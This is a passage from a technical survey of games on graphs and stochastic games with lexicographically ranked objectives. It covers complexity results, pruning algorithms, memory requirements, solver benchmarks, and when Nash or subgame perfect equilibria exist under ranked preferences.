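The value is 011, but this does not mean that aims 2 and 3 will always hold. Under the strategy that achieves this value, a play through v₁ and v₅ misses aim 2 but meets aim 1 instead.

The computational complexity of a test depends strongly on the type of aim. Two types have not been defined yet. A co-Büchi condition holds if the play eventually stays in a given set of vertices forever. An explicit Muller condition lists several sets of vertices and holds if the set of vertices that the play visits infinitely often is one of those listed.

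| Type of aims | Testing a threshold | Player's memory | Opponent's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability or safety | PSPACE-complete | exponential | exponential |
| Büchi | polynomial time | linear | none |
| Co-Büchi | polynomial time | none | linear |
| Explicit Muller | polynomial time | exponential | exponential |
| Parity | PSPACE-complete | exponential | exponential |

Visiting sets infinitely often is easier than visiting them once. Take the threshold 011 again, with three Büchi aims for the sets B₁, B₂ and B₃. It requires aim 1, or both aims 2 and 3, which is the same as requiring "aim 1 or 2" and "aim 1 or 3". A play meets "aim 1 or 2" exactly when it visits the combined set B₁ ∪ B₂ infinitely often, which is a single Büchi condition. The player therefore has to keep returning to both B₁ ∪ B₂ and B₁ ∪ B₃. It can visit such sets in turn, remembering only which one comes next.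 Bruyère and colleagues prove that meeting a lexicographic threshold always reduces to visiting each of at most n such sets infinitely often.

The counting order has no such short form because there are many ways to meet, say, ten aims out of twenty. Its threshold problem for Büchi aims is co-NP-complete, so a strict ranking is easier to compute with than a count of equally important aims.

With reachability aims, the player has to remember which targets it has already visited. The ranking doesn't make this easier when the threshold is 11…1, because the player must then visit every target. Safety aims are hard because the roles are reversed, and the opponent must make the play enter every bad set to prevent even the lowest safety aim from holding alone. For parity aims, a ranked threshold can express combinations of conditions that are PSPACE-complete to solve, so the problem stays hard even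 though a game with one parity condition is now in P.

These results let the number of aims grow with the input. In practice it is usually small, and Bruyère and colleagues show that for any fixed number of aims (and, for parity aims, a fixed number of colours) the running time is polynomial in the size of the graph. The constant can still be large. With n reachability or safety aims, its main factor is 2ⁿ, which is 8 for three aims and about a million for twenty. For parity aims it is M^M, where M is 2 to the power of the total number of colours, so two aims with two colours each already give 16¹⁶, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. The parity bound therefore describes how the running time grows with the graph, but it is a poor guide to what a solver could do.

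### Ranked averages

Much of the interest in ranked aims within synthesis arose because a program can satisfy its specification and still be bad. In *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives*, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009) give the example of an arbiter, which shares a resource among clients. The specification requires that every request eventually gets a grant and that two clients never get grants at once. An arbiter that hands out grants in rotation, even when no one has asked, satisfies it. A designer can add rules against unnecessary grants, but Bloem and colleagues point out that such rules are easy to forget, difficult to get right, and often make the specification unachievable. They prefer to keep the firm requirements short and rank the programs that satisfy them.

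One way to rank strategies is to put rewards on the moves and compare the long-run averages. Suppose an arbiter serves one client and must grant each request at once or one step later. One arbiter always grants, another grants as soon as a request arrives, and another delays when it can. If every step without a grant earns 1, their worst-case averages are 0, 0 and ½, in that order, so the delaying arbiter is best. If only unnecessary grants forfeit the reward, the averages are 0, 1 and 1, and the prompt and delaying arbiters tie. A second, lower-ranked reward for speed would break the tie. With two clients, the ranking can also put one client ahead of the other. If both send a request at the same moment, serving client 1 first gives averages of (1, ½) and serving client 2 first gives (½, 1), so serving client 1 first is better when client 1 ranks higher.

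When the running averages do not converge, Bloem and colleagues take the lower limit of the whole list in the lexicographic order. If the averages alternate between (1, 1) and (2, 0), this limit is (1, 1). Taking the lower limit of each entry separately would give (1, 0), which the averages never approach.

Bloem and colleagues first prove that both sides have positional optimal strategies. When both play positionally, the play ends in a cycle of at most |V| moves, where |V| is the number of vertices, so only the averages of such cycles matter. The rewards are whole numbers. If two cycles of lengths n₁ and n₂ have different level 1 averages, these differ by at least 1/(n₁n₂), which is no less than 1/|V|². Their level 2 averages differ by at most R₂, the largest level 2 reward. The single reward

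r = (|V|²R₂ + 1)·r₁ + r₂

therefore ranks cycles correctly, because even the smallest difference at level 1 outweighs the largest at level 2. A game with 100 vertices and level 2 rewards up to 10 needs a weight of 100,001. Unlike on the square-root curve, where the amount of speeding could be arbitrarily small, no sacrifice at level 1 is smaller than 1/|V|² here.

Because the merged game is an ordinary mean-payoff game, ranked averages were placed in both NP and co-NP in 2009. In October 2026, *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) still described a polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games as a major open question. A month later, Kalai reported an algorithm for turn-based stochastic games that answers it, since a mean-payoff game converts into such a game in polynomial time. The merged weights have only polynomially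 many digits, so ranked averages are in P for any number of levels. Ranked reachability aims, by contrast, become PSPACE-complete when the number of levels can grow.

Most solvers use strategy iteration, which improves a positional strategy step by step until no change helps. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity* proves that a variant of it takes polynomial time on average when small random noise is added to the weights, which helps to explain why strategy iteration is fast in practice. The guarantee is less useful for a merged ranking, because the level 2 rewards are tiny compared with the level 1 weight, and noise proportional to the largest weight would outweigh them.

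A firm requirement such as "every request eventually gets a grant" is a parity condition, and Bloem and colleagues put it above the averages. Memory then becomes a problem. In their example, the player collects 10 for every turn it stays at one vertex but must visit another vertex infinitely often, and the two moves of each round trip earn only 10 together. A player that stays for K turns between trips averages

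(10K + 10)/(K + 2) = 10 − 10/(K + 2).

Every K leaves room for improvement. An average of exactly 10 requires ever longer stays, and so an unbounded counter, which no finite controller has. Bloem and colleagues prove that for any margin ε > 0, some finite-memory strategy comes within ε of the best value. Here K = 99 gives about 9.90. They also prove that if any finite-memory strategy is exactly optimal, then a positional one is too, so when no positional strategy is optimal, no finite amount of memory is enough.

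An arbiter can have a milder form of the ambulance's problem. Suppose its first aim is to answer every request eventually, with no deadline, and its second is to grant as rarely as possible. The closer it gets to the optimum, the longer it will make its clients wait. The designer can prevent that by ranking quick answers above rare grants.

### Pruning repaired for games with chance

*Stochastic games with lexicographic objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2023) studies the same question for games that involve chance. Each state belongs to the player or the opponent, who chooses an action, and the action sets the probabilities of the possible next states. The aims are reachability and safety conditions, ranked in any order. A pair of strategies produces a list of probabilities, one for each aim, and the player wants this list to be lexicographically high.

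Their main example shows how pruning fails here. The player is at state r. Aim 1 is to reach a target and aim 2 is to avoid a danger zone. There are three actions:

- "Back" leads to a state q, whose only action returns to r.
- "Left" leads to t or u, each with probability ½.
- "Right" leads to t or v, each with probability ½.

State t is a target but lies in the danger zone, and u is in the danger zone without being a target. State v leads to u or to a harmless state w, each with probability ½. Once the play reaches t, u or w, it stays there for ever. "Left" gives (½, 0), because the play always ends in the danger zone. "Right" is the best choice because it gives (½, ¼), with the play ending in w a quarter of the time. Pruning removes "left" and keeps "right" but also "back", because q has the same value as r. If the player then considers only aim 2, it moves between r and q for ever and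 gets (0, 1).

The repair relies on what Chatterjee and colleagues call the final set. It contains every state where the play has reached a target of a reachability aim, and every state from which the player can no longer have a positive chance of achieving any reachability aim without sacrificing a more important aim. They prove that, if every target and danger zone consists of states that the play cannot leave, a positional strategy is optimal exactly when it uses only unpruned actions and reaches the final set with probability 1 whatever the opponent does.

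In the example the final set is t, u, v and w. The algorithm handles the safety aim as follows.

1. It computes the probability of staying safe from each state of the final set. This is 0 for t and u, ½ for v and 1 for w.
2. It treats these probabilities as prizes. The player collects one when it first enters the final set and gets nothing if it never does.
3. It finds the strategy with the highest expected prize. "Back" for ever earns 0 and "right" earns ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = ¼.

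A prize of ½ is equivalent to a coin toss that leads to a target half the time, so step 3 is again a reachability problem. The algorithm needs only a solver for single aims. It calls the solver once for each reachability aim and twice for each safety aim, and after each aim it deletes the suboptimal actions of both sides.

The algorithm also has to combine the strategies for each aim into one. For a new reachability aim, it uses the new strategy only in states where that aim has a positive chance of being met, and keeps the old strategy elsewhere. For a safety aim, it plays for safety inside the final set and for the prize outside it.

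### Why a few bits of memory are enough

The play can usually leave a target or danger zone after entering it, and then positional strategies no longer suffice. Chatterjee and colleagues divide such a game into stages, with a new stage starting when the play first enters one of these sets. Entering a target set permanently meets a reachability aim, and entering a danger zone permanently loses a safety aim, so the rest of the game is the same game with fewer aims. The player's prospects depend only on the current state and the aims still undecided, so the player needs to remember only one bit per aim. Within a stage, a positional strategy is optimal. With n aims there are up to 2ⁿ − 1 stages, and some games require that many memory states.

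The algorithm solves the stages with fewer aims first and uses their values as prizes in the earlier stages. For the ambulance, entering u loses aim 2 and leaves aim 1 with value 1. The bridge therefore becomes an end state with prizes (1, 0), and the ambulance crosses because it must reach the final set.

An optimal strategy may meet a less important aim first. In one example, the player can move from state p to the target of aim 1, the more important aim, or to the target of aim 2. The opponent controls the target of aim 1 and can hold the play there, so the player visits the target of aim 2 first, returns to p and then goes to the target of aim 1. A positional strategy cannot do this because it always makes the same move at p.

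A game is determined if it makes no difference which side commits to a strategy first. Stochastic games with a single reachability or safety aim are determined. Ranked combinations of these aims are determined too, because each step of the solution solves a game with one aim. A designer can therefore publish the controller's strategy without lowering what it guarantees.

For a fixed number of aims, Chatterjee and colleagues place the threshold problem in both NP and co-NP, the same bound that applied to a single aim in 2023. With the polynomial-time solver of November 2026, their algorithm runs in polynomial time in this case. When the number of aims can grow, the problem is PSPACE-hard, and their upper bound is NEXPTIME ∩ co-NEXPTIME, where NEXPTIME is the exponential counterpart of NP. The new solver lowers this upper bound to exponential time, because the game has at most exponentially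 many combinations of a state and a set of undecided aims. The 2023 paper left open whether polynomial memory is enough, because the probabilities may need exponentially many digits.

### Run times, and what is left for the second aim

Chatterjee and colleagues built their algorithm into PRISM-games, a tool for analysing stochastic games, and ran it on a quad-core computer with 4 GB of memory allocated to the program. The table shows the largest version of each of their four case studies. "Separate" is the total time for solving each aim on its own. The last column gives the average number of actions per state before pruning and after each round of pruning.

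| Case study | Aims, most important first | States | Ranked | Separate | Actions per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice game, 50 throws | win; draw | 96,295 | 3 s | 2 s | 1.48, 1.48 |
| Urban driving | no accident; arrive | 502 | under 1 s | under 1 s | 1.56, 1.07 |
| Rescue robot, 10 × 10 grid | save the person; avoid damage | 400,000 | 548 s | 435 s | 2.52, 1.01 |
| Intruder, 20 × 20 grid | avoid the observer; leave; find treasure | 1,436,404 | 281 s | 172 s | 2.13, 1.51, 1.37 |

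Solving the ranked aims together took about 26% more time than solving them separately for the rescue robot, and about 63% more for the intruder. The number of stages was not a problem, since the intruder game used only four of its seven. But none of the case studies has more than three aims, and Chatterjee and colleagues knew of no natural example with many more.

The last column is relevant to the objection that lower levels hardly ever matter. After the first round of pruning, the rescue robot's game has 1.01 actions per state, so the second aim has almost no effect on the robot's choices. The robot avoids damage only where doing so does not reduce the chance of saving the person at all. In the dice game, pruning removes almost no actions, so nearly all of them remain available for pursuing the second aim. A designer can check this number after the first round to see whether the lower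 aims have any effect.

These experiments measure speed better than correctness. PRISM-games has no exact solver for stochastic games, so the implementation used value iteration, which updates estimates until they change by no more than 10⁻⁸, but pruning depends on exact ties. If two actions are equally good for aim 1 but their estimates differ in the ninth decimal place, a strict comparison deletes one of them, perhaps the only one that is good for aim 2. Allowing a tolerance avoids this but introduces slack, which has the same drawbacks here as elsewhere. The model's transition probabilities are usually estimates too, and a tiny correction to one can break a tie at level 1 and completely change the outcome at level 2.

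### When there is no opponent

A Markov decision process is a stochastic game with only one player. For these processes, Chatterjee and colleagues can rank any aims expressible in linear temporal logic, including Büchi and parity conditions. They write each aim as a Streett condition, which is a list of pairs of sets. A play meets the condition if, for every pair whose first set it visits infinitely often, it also visits the second set infinitely often. Streett conditions are easy to combine, because requiring two of them together gives another Streett condition, whose list joins the two lists.

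With probability 1, the play eventually stays inside an end component, a group of states in which the player can remain forever and visit every state again and again. The end component it stays in determines what can happen infinitely often. Within an end component, the player can meet a Streett condition either with probability 1 or not at all. For each end component, the algorithm goes through the aims in order of importance, adding each one to a joint condition if the player can still meet the whole condition and skipping it otherwise. This produces a list of ones and zeros showing which aims were added. The player must then try to reach components with good lists, which is a ranked reachability problem. These steps take polynomial time, but translating aims from temporal logic into Streett conditions can be doubly exponential in the length of the formulas.

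One example is a cleaning robot that starts on the upper floor of a house. If it tries to clean the stairs, it falls with probability ½, and after a fall it can clean only the ground floor. Its aims are to clean the upper floor again and again, to clean the stairs once, and to clean the ground floor again and again.

| Ranking | Upper floor | Stairs | Ground floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper floor, stairs, ground floor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
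| Stairs, upper floor, ground floor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ground floor, stairs, upper floor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

With the upper floor first, the robot never goes near the stairs, since any attempt might cost it the upper floor.

On most models the method was faster than a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error and doesn't guarantee its answers. On a grid of 4 × 7 cells, the method took less than a second and the learning algorithm took 44 seconds. On the largest model, a drone on a road network with 11,448 states and 6,578 end components, the method was slower, taking 1,367 seconds compared with 213 for the learning algorithm.

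The method does not work in games with an opponent, who can prevent the play from staying in an end component or from visiting all of it. Different states of the same component may therefore have different values. Chatterjee and colleagues left ranked Büchi and parity aims in stochastic games as an open problem. Bruyère and colleagues had already solved the problem for games without chance.

### Several aims without a ranking

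A designer who doesn't want to rank the aims can instead require a minimum probability for each, such as reaching X and Y with probability at least ½ each. The achievable combinations have a Pareto frontier. In a stochastic game, this question is much harder than the ranked one because the game may not be determined, meaning that the result can depend on who commits to a strategy first. In one such game, a fair coin decides whether the player or the opponent chooses between X and Y. Let a be the probability that the player would choose X, and b the probability that the opponent would. The play reaches X with probability (a + b)/2 and Y with the remaining probability, so both requirements are met exactly when a + b = 1. If the opponent commits to b first, the player can choose a = 1 − b and succeed. If the player commits to a first, the opponent can choose any b other than 1 − a, and the player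 fails.

Ranking X above Y removes the difficulty. The player always chooses X, the opponent always chooses Y, and the value is (½, ½) whoever commits first. If the opponent chose X instead, the result would be (1, 0), which violates the demand on Y, but a player who ranks X first prefers it to (½, ½).

For unranked aims, it is not clear that an algorithm exists. *Decidability Results for Multi-objective Stochastic Games* (Brenguier and Forejt, 2016) gives algorithms for determined games and for two-aim games that are certain to stop, but leaves the general case open. The problem was still open for several reachability aims when *Approximating Values of Generalized-Reachability Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Chatterjee et al., 2019) showed how to approximate the frontier with an algorithm that can stop at any time and report its current error. *Stochastic Games with Disjunctions of Multiple Objectives*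 (Winkler and Weininger, 2021) reports, in its survey of earlier results, that the exact problem is undecidable if players cannot randomise.

If the demanded point lies exactly on the frontier, an approximation can't be used to determine whether the player can achieve it, however small the error. *Bidding Games on Markov Decision Processes with Quantitative Reachability Objectives* (2024) observes that existing algorithms assume this does not happen. Engineers can often accept that assumption, since a demand of 0.95 seldom has to be exact.

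The general question was still open in February 2026, when Graf, Lin and Majumdar (2026) settled several cases in *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*. In these cases, each demand is that a reachability or safety condition holds with probability 1 or with positive probability. If the player must meet all the demands, the game is determined and deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete. The proof is short when all the demands are for positive probability, because the player just needs a winning strategy for each demand separately and picks one at random at the start. Deciding who wins is also PSPACE-complete if meeting any one demand is enough, and for any mixture of "and" and "or" in which all demands are of the same type. If a mixture includes both types, the game may not be determined, and the problem is NEXPTIME-hard. Graf and colleagues do not know whether it is decidable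 in general.

Rational verification requires the case in which all demands must hold. There, the player is considering leaving an equilibrium, and the opponent is the coalition of all the other players, who try to make leaving unprofitable.

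## When an equilibrium exists among players with ranked aims

In every equilibrium of the junction game, each driver makes a definite move. Some other games have equilibria only if the players may randomise. In matching pennies, two players simultaneously show Heads or Tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. For any pair of definite moves, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so no such pair is an equilibrium.

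A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over moves. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, both players show Heads with probability ½ (*A Primer on Strategic Games*, 2011). The theorem assumes that each player maximises the expected value of a single number. It fails for ranked aims, as adding one aim to matching pennies shows.

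### Matching pennies with a second aim

Suppose player 1 wants to win at level 1 and to show Heads at level 2, while player 2 only wants to win. A guard is in player 1's position if an intruder may come to either of two gates and the guard would rather walk to the nearer one, other things being equal. Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show Heads. The coins match with probability

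pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + p(2q − 1).

Player 1 wants the list (probability of a match, p) to be lexicographically high. No choice of p and q is an equilibrium:

1. Any equilibrium of the ranked game is also an equilibrium of the level 1 game. If a player could raise the chance of winning by changing strategy, the change would be an improvement in the ranked game too, whatever it did at level 2.
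2. The only equilibrium of the level 1 game is p = q = ½. If q > ½, a match becomes more likely as p rises, so player 1 always shows Heads. Player 2 should then always show Tails, which contradicts q > ½. If q < ½, player 1 always shows Tails, and player 2 should always show Heads, which is again a contradiction. So q = ½. Player 2 wins with probability p + q(1 − 2p), which is highest at q = 0 or q = 1 unless p = ½. So p = ½ too.
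3. When q = ½, the coins match with probability ½ whatever player 1 does. Player 1's list is (½, p), and always showing Heads raises it from (½, ½) to (½, 1). The only candidate is therefore not an equilibrium.

A player who randomises in equilibrium must find all the moves in the mixture equally good. Player 1 shows Heads half the time only because player 2 could exploit any other proportion. With a single aim, player 1 has no reason either to keep that proportion or to change it, but the level 2 aim adds a reason to change it.

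The usual proof of Nash's theorem relies on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires a form of continuity in the best replies. If the opponent's strategies and the best replies to them both approach limits, the limit of the replies must be a best reply to the limit of the strategies. *Distribution-Valued Games* (Bürgin, 2021) identifies this as the step that fails. Suppose player 2 shows Heads with probability ½ − 1/(2n). For every n, player 1's only best reply is Tails. As n grows, the probability approaches ½, where the only best reply is Heads. The lexicographic order jumps in the same way, since (1/n, 0) is higher than (0, 1) for every n, but the limit (0, 0) is lower.

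A weighted sum has no such jump. If player 1 maximises the probability of a match plus εp, for a small positive ε, then p = ½ and q = (1 − ε)/2 is an equilibrium. Player 2 shows Heads slightly less than half the time, which offsets player 1's preference for Heads. A strict ranking would need a nonzero offset smaller than every positive real number. The hyperreal numbers include such offsets, but no physical random device can produce one.

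### A mistaken belief and its correction

*On the Foundations of Game Theory* (Fishburn, 1972) showed that rankings can cause difficulties in game theory, using counterexamples that include the game above. Game theorists had believed otherwise for almost two decades. In 1954 Robert Thrall wrote that non-Archimedean utilities, which drop the continuity assumption, were "perfectly satisfactory for game theory". Later authors repeated this view, and Fishburn admitted that he had believed it too.

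Fishburn also examined what each player can guarantee. Player 1 can guarantee at most (½, ½), by showing Heads half the time. Player 2 can hold player 1 down to (½, 1), but no lower. These values differ, so the game is not determined, unlike the ranked turn-based games of the previous section.

In another of Fishburn's games, one player has no best guarantee. A guard wants above all to catch an intruder at the vault and, at level 2, to catch one at the shop. The intruder wants the opposite, and each of them picks one place. If the guard goes to the vault with any positive probability a, the intruder goes to the shop and is caught there with probability 1 − a. A smaller a is therefore better for the guard, but if a is zero, the intruder robs the vault in safety. The guard can guarantee (0, 0.99) or (0, 0.999), and can always improve the guarantee by choosing a smaller positive a.

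*Endogenous games with goals* (2013) gives another example of a game with no equilibrium. Each player has two moves and ranks the probability of reaching a goal above expected payoff. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) address a different question in *Lexicographic Probabilities*, where they use non-Archimedean methods to characterise stricter versions of Nash equilibrium.

### When a mixed equilibrium survives the ranking

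Bürgin gives conditions for two-player games. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium of the ranked game if it is an equilibrium at every level separately, but this condition isn't necessary. Every equilibrium of the ranked game must be an equilibrium at level 1, and each player must be indifferent at every level between all the moves in their mixture. These two conditions are also sufficient if every unused move is strictly worse at level 1, because an advantage at level 2 can't make up for a loss at level 1.

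An equilibrium in definite moves meets the indifference condition automatically, because no player mixes moves. So if each player's move is the only best reply at level 1, the equilibrium remains one whatever the payoffs at lower levels. A mixed equilibrium meets the condition only by coincidence, unless the lower levels have a special structure. Bürgin proves that if all payoffs are independent draws from one continuous distribution, a ranked game has a genuinely mixed equilibrium with probability 0. Such a game then has an equilibrium only if its level 1 game has one in definite moves.

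| Moves per player | Chance of an equilibrium, unrelated interests | Chance of an equilibrium, opposite interests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 67% |
| 3 | 79% | 30% |
| 10 or more | approaches 63% | about 1 in 9,000 at 10, falling towards 0 |

Engineers choose payoffs rather than drawing them at random, and their costs often tie exactly, for example when every safe speed has cost zero. The figures show what to expect when the design produces no such ties.

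The mistake also affects software. Bürgin studied a method that compares risks by their worst losses, which amounts to a lexicographic comparison when there are finitely many possible losses. The published argument that equilibria exist under this method used a theorem that assumes single-number payoffs. When a game has no equilibrium, the accompanying package, HyRiM, appears to return an equilibrium of the level 1 game. A user can test such an answer by checking whether any move in a player's mixture does better than the others at a lower level.

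### Nash equilibria when players take turns

If player 1 has to show the coin first, player 2 always wins. Player 1 can do nothing about level 1, so player 1 shows Heads for the sake of level 2. This equilibrium doesn't need randomisation because player 1 can't hide the move.

*Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria* (2007) formally proves that finite turn-based games are guaranteed to have a Nash equilibrium and a subgame perfect equilibrium exactly when no player's preferences form a cycle. A strict ranking never produces a cycle. *Infinite sequential Nash equilibrium* (Le Roux, 2013) extends the guarantee of a Nash equilibrium to a large class of infinite games, provided that no player has an endless chain of better and better outcomes.

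Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2025) prove in *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations* that a game on a graph always has a Nash equilibrium with finite-memory strategies if two conditions hold. First, each player's preference must be a preorder, meaning that "at least as good as" is transitive and every play is at least as good as itself. Second, the plays must fall into finitely many classes of equally good plays, each of which a parity automaton can recognise. A player with n ranked aims has at most 2ⁿ classes, one for each combination of aims met and missed. The theorem therefore covers every ranking of reachability, safety, Büchi and parity aims, but not mean payoffs in general.

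The proof constructs an equilibrium from the guarantees of the previous section.

1. For each player and each history, treat the others as one hostile coalition. "The play is at least as good as this class" is a parity condition, so one side can enforce it or the other can prevent it. As there are finitely many classes, there is a best class that the player can guarantee. This is the player's value after that history.
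2. Let each player follow a strategy that guarantees the current value, and change to another only when the value changes. Consider the highest value that a player reaches along the resulting play. From that moment the player is following a strategy that guarantees this value. The value can't drop later, because the coalition would then be able to break the guarantee. So the final result is at least as good as the player's value at every point along the play.
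3. If a player leaves this play, the others know who it was, because each vertex has one owner. They then act as the hostile coalition and hold the player to the value at that point. The player would have done at least as well by staying.
4. If a preorder leaves some classes unranked, extend it to a complete ranking of the classes and apply steps 1 to 3. A player who would not gain under the complete ranking would not gain under the original one either.

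Both conditions matter even with only one player, where an equilibrium is a play that the player would not exchange for another. Suppose a maintenance robot must eventually replace a part (level 1) and should do so as late as possible (level 2). Never replacing it fails level 1, and replacing it after k steps is worse than after k + 1. Each waiting time forms its own class, so there are infinitely many classes and no best play. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin use a game of this kind to show that an equilibrium may not exist.

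For the other condition, *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a player chooses once between a and b. The player prefers b to a and also a to b, so whichever it chooses, it prefers the other. Slack can cause the same problem because it can also make comparisons form a cycle, as with the driver's routes B, C and G.

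### The exit-or-pass game

The punishments in step 3 may be empty threats, so the proof does not provide a subgame perfect equilibrium. Such an equilibrium may not exist, even with two players and three outcomes. Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues illustrate this with a game they credit to Solan and Vieille's *Deterministic Multi-Player Dynkin Games* (2003). Player 1 moves first and can exit to c or pass. Player 2 can then exit to d or pass the move back to player 1. If neither player exits, the play loops forever.

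Player 1 prefers d to c and c to looping. Player 2 prefers looping to d and d to c. Both orders are two-level rankings. Player 1 wants someone to exit (level 1) and the play to reach d (level 2). Player 2 wants to avoid c (level 1) and wants nobody to exit (level 2).

| Outcome | Player 1 (exit, reach d) | Player 2 (avoid c, no exit) |
|---|---|---|
| Play loops for ever | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Player 1 exits to c | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
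| Player 2 exits to d | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The game has Nash equilibria, as the theorem requires. In one, player 1 passes once and threatens to exit on every later turn, and player 2 always exits. Player 1 gets the best possible result, and if player 2 passed instead, the result would only be c. But if player 2 passed once, player 1 would do better to pass again and wait for player 2 to exit, so the threat is not credible.

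Now suppose that some pair of strategies is stable after every history.

1. Whenever it is player 1's turn, someone will eventually exit. Otherwise player 1 would gain by exiting at once, which gives (1, 0) instead of (0, 0).
2. Whenever it is player 2's turn, the play will end at d. It can't end at c, because player 2 would exit first to avoid that. It can't loop either, because if player 2 passes, it is player 1's turn and step 1 applies.
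3. Player 1 therefore always passes. Passing leads to d and gives (1, 1), while exiting gives (1, 0).
4. If player 1 always passes, player 2 can pass for ever too and get (1, 1) instead of (1, 0). So the strategies are not stable after all.

The argument does not depend on how much the players remember. It also rules out randomised strategies if each "will" means "with probability 1" and the players compare lists of probabilities.

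In matching pennies, the ranking itself prevented an equilibrium, and giving level 2 any positive weight restored one. Here, replacing the ranking with weights would not change the order of the three outcomes, so payoffs of 0, 1 and 2 would lead to the same contradiction in pure strategies. The contradiction comes from how the two orders interact in a game with no last turn.

A deadline removes it. Suppose the game stops after a fixed number of turns, counts as a loop if nobody has exited, and gives player 1 at least two turns. Player 1 exits on their last turn, because player 2 won't exit after it. Player 2 therefore exits on the turn before, to avoid c, so player 1 can safely pass on the turn before that. The play ends at d no matter how distant the deadline is.

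Another remedy is to accept a small loss. Let player 2 always exit, and let player 1 exit with a small probability x on each turn. Player 2 then has no reason to pass, since passing risks c. Player 1 gets (1, 1 − x) instead of the available (1, 1), losing x at level 2 and nothing at level 1. Solan and Vieille prove that approximate subgame perfect equilibria of this kind exist in stop-or-continue games whose players move in a fixed order. These equilibria can require randomisation. *Non-existence of subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium* (2015) notes that Solan and Vieille's example has no such equilibrium in pure strategies when the permitted loss is small enough.

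Le Roux (2015), in *Infinite subgame perfect equilibrium in the Hausdorff difference hierarchy*, shows how far the problem extends. The result concerns outcomes of low topological complexity, which include combinations of reachability and safety conditions but not Büchi conditions in general. If no player is indifferent between two different outcomes, a subgame perfect equilibrium is guaranteed exactly when two patterns are absent. One is an endless chain of improvements. The other is the pattern of the exit-or-pass game, in which two players a and b and three outcomes x, y and z satisfy

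z <ₐ y <ₐ x and x <_b z <_b y,

where y <ₐ x means that a prefers x to y. Here a is player 2, b is player 1, and x, y and z are looping, d and c. A designer with a short list of outcomes can search for this pattern by hand. Finding it doesn't prove that a particular game lacks an equilibrium, only that some game with these preferences does. With ties, the test remains valid for two players but not for three.

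### Predictions and controllers without an equilibrium

If a game has no equilibrium, the players will still do something, but equilibrium theory can't be used to predict what. In rational verification, a property can then hold in every equilibrium only because there are none. The exit-or-pass game has no subgame perfect equilibrium, so "every subgame perfect equilibrium reaches d" and "every subgame perfect equilibrium avoids d" are both true. A designer who checks a property in all equilibria should first confirm that at least one exists. For graph games with finitely many regular classes, an algorithm can decide this in exponential time.

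An equilibrium is a weak prediction if the players have no way to find it. *A Semi-Potential for Finite and Infinite Sequential Games (Extended Abstract)* (2016) studies finite turn-based games in which players improve their strategies one at a time and change only choices that affect the new course of play. This process is guaranteed to stop if and only if no player's preferences form a cycle. Players with strict rankings therefore reach a Nash equilibrium this way. In matching pennies with simultaneous moves, best replies cycle forever, so a solver that fails to converge on such a game may be working correctly.

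Designing a controller doesn't require an equilibrium if a guarantee is enough. In the exit-or-pass game, player 1 can secure (1, 0) by exiting at once, whatever player 2 does. In matching pennies, player 1 can secure (½, ½) by randomising. If the controller for player 1 were instead built by predicting that player 2 will show Heads half the time and using level 2 to break the tie, it would show Heads in every round, and an opponent who noticed would win every time.

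## Computing equilibria in games on graphs

The proof that ranked turn-based games have Nash equilibria relies on the threat that all the other players will jointly punish anyone who leaves the agreed play. Algorithms use this idea to test a candidate play. For each player, they check whether the others together can make every departure unprofitable. If so, the play and the punishments form an equilibrium. Otherwise, no equilibrium produces that play.

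### Testing one candidate

Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin give a four-vertex game that can be described as a delivery round. A courier starts at a depot and drives to either a kiosk or a gate. At the gate, a guard either lets the courier through to a customer or sends the courier back to the depot. The kiosk and the customer both lead back to the depot. The courier wants to reach the customer in as few moves as possible, while the guard wants the courier to visit the kiosk again and again.

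If the courier drives to the gate forever and the guard always refuses, the play passes the test. This is because the courier wants to reach the customer and the guard wants kiosk visits, but each can prevent what the other wants. The play in which the guard admits the courier, who then shuttles between depot and kiosk forever, also passes, and both players prefer it.

Suppose the courier also has a second aim, ranked below the first, of visiting the kiosk again and again. The first play is then no longer an equilibrium, because the courier can drive to the kiosk instead of the gate and the guard cannot stop it. Neither choice reaches the customer, so they tie at level 1, and the kiosk is better at level 2. The second play is still an equilibrium. Adding a second aim destroyed the only equilibrium in matching pennies, but here it removes a bad equilibrium and leaves a better one.

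The general test takes a lasso, a play made of a finite beginning and a cycle repeated forever. For each player i, the algorithm builds a two-player game between i and the coalition of the others. A position records the current vertex and how the actual play so far compares with the lasso. The coalition wins if i does not prefer the actual play to the lasso. The lasso is an equilibrium outcome exactly when, for every player i, the coalition wins from every vertex of the lasso that belongs to i. Each of these games is a parity game, and parity games can be converted into tests of this kind, so the two problems are equally hard up to a polynomial. Any fast algorithm for parity games, including the one Kalai reported, therefore also speeds up this test.

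What remains is to find a candidate, and a game usually has infinitely many plays. The methods below differ mainly in how they search.

### Yes-or-no aims under different orders

*Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* (Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues, 2015) is about finding equilibria in games where all players move at once. The players see which states the game visits but not who chose which action. When the game reaches an unexpected state, they can tell that someone departed from the plan, but not always who. Suppose three devices share a radio channel, only device 1 is due to transmit, and the state records only that a collision occurred. Devices 2 and 3 are both suspects, so the punishment has to work against either.

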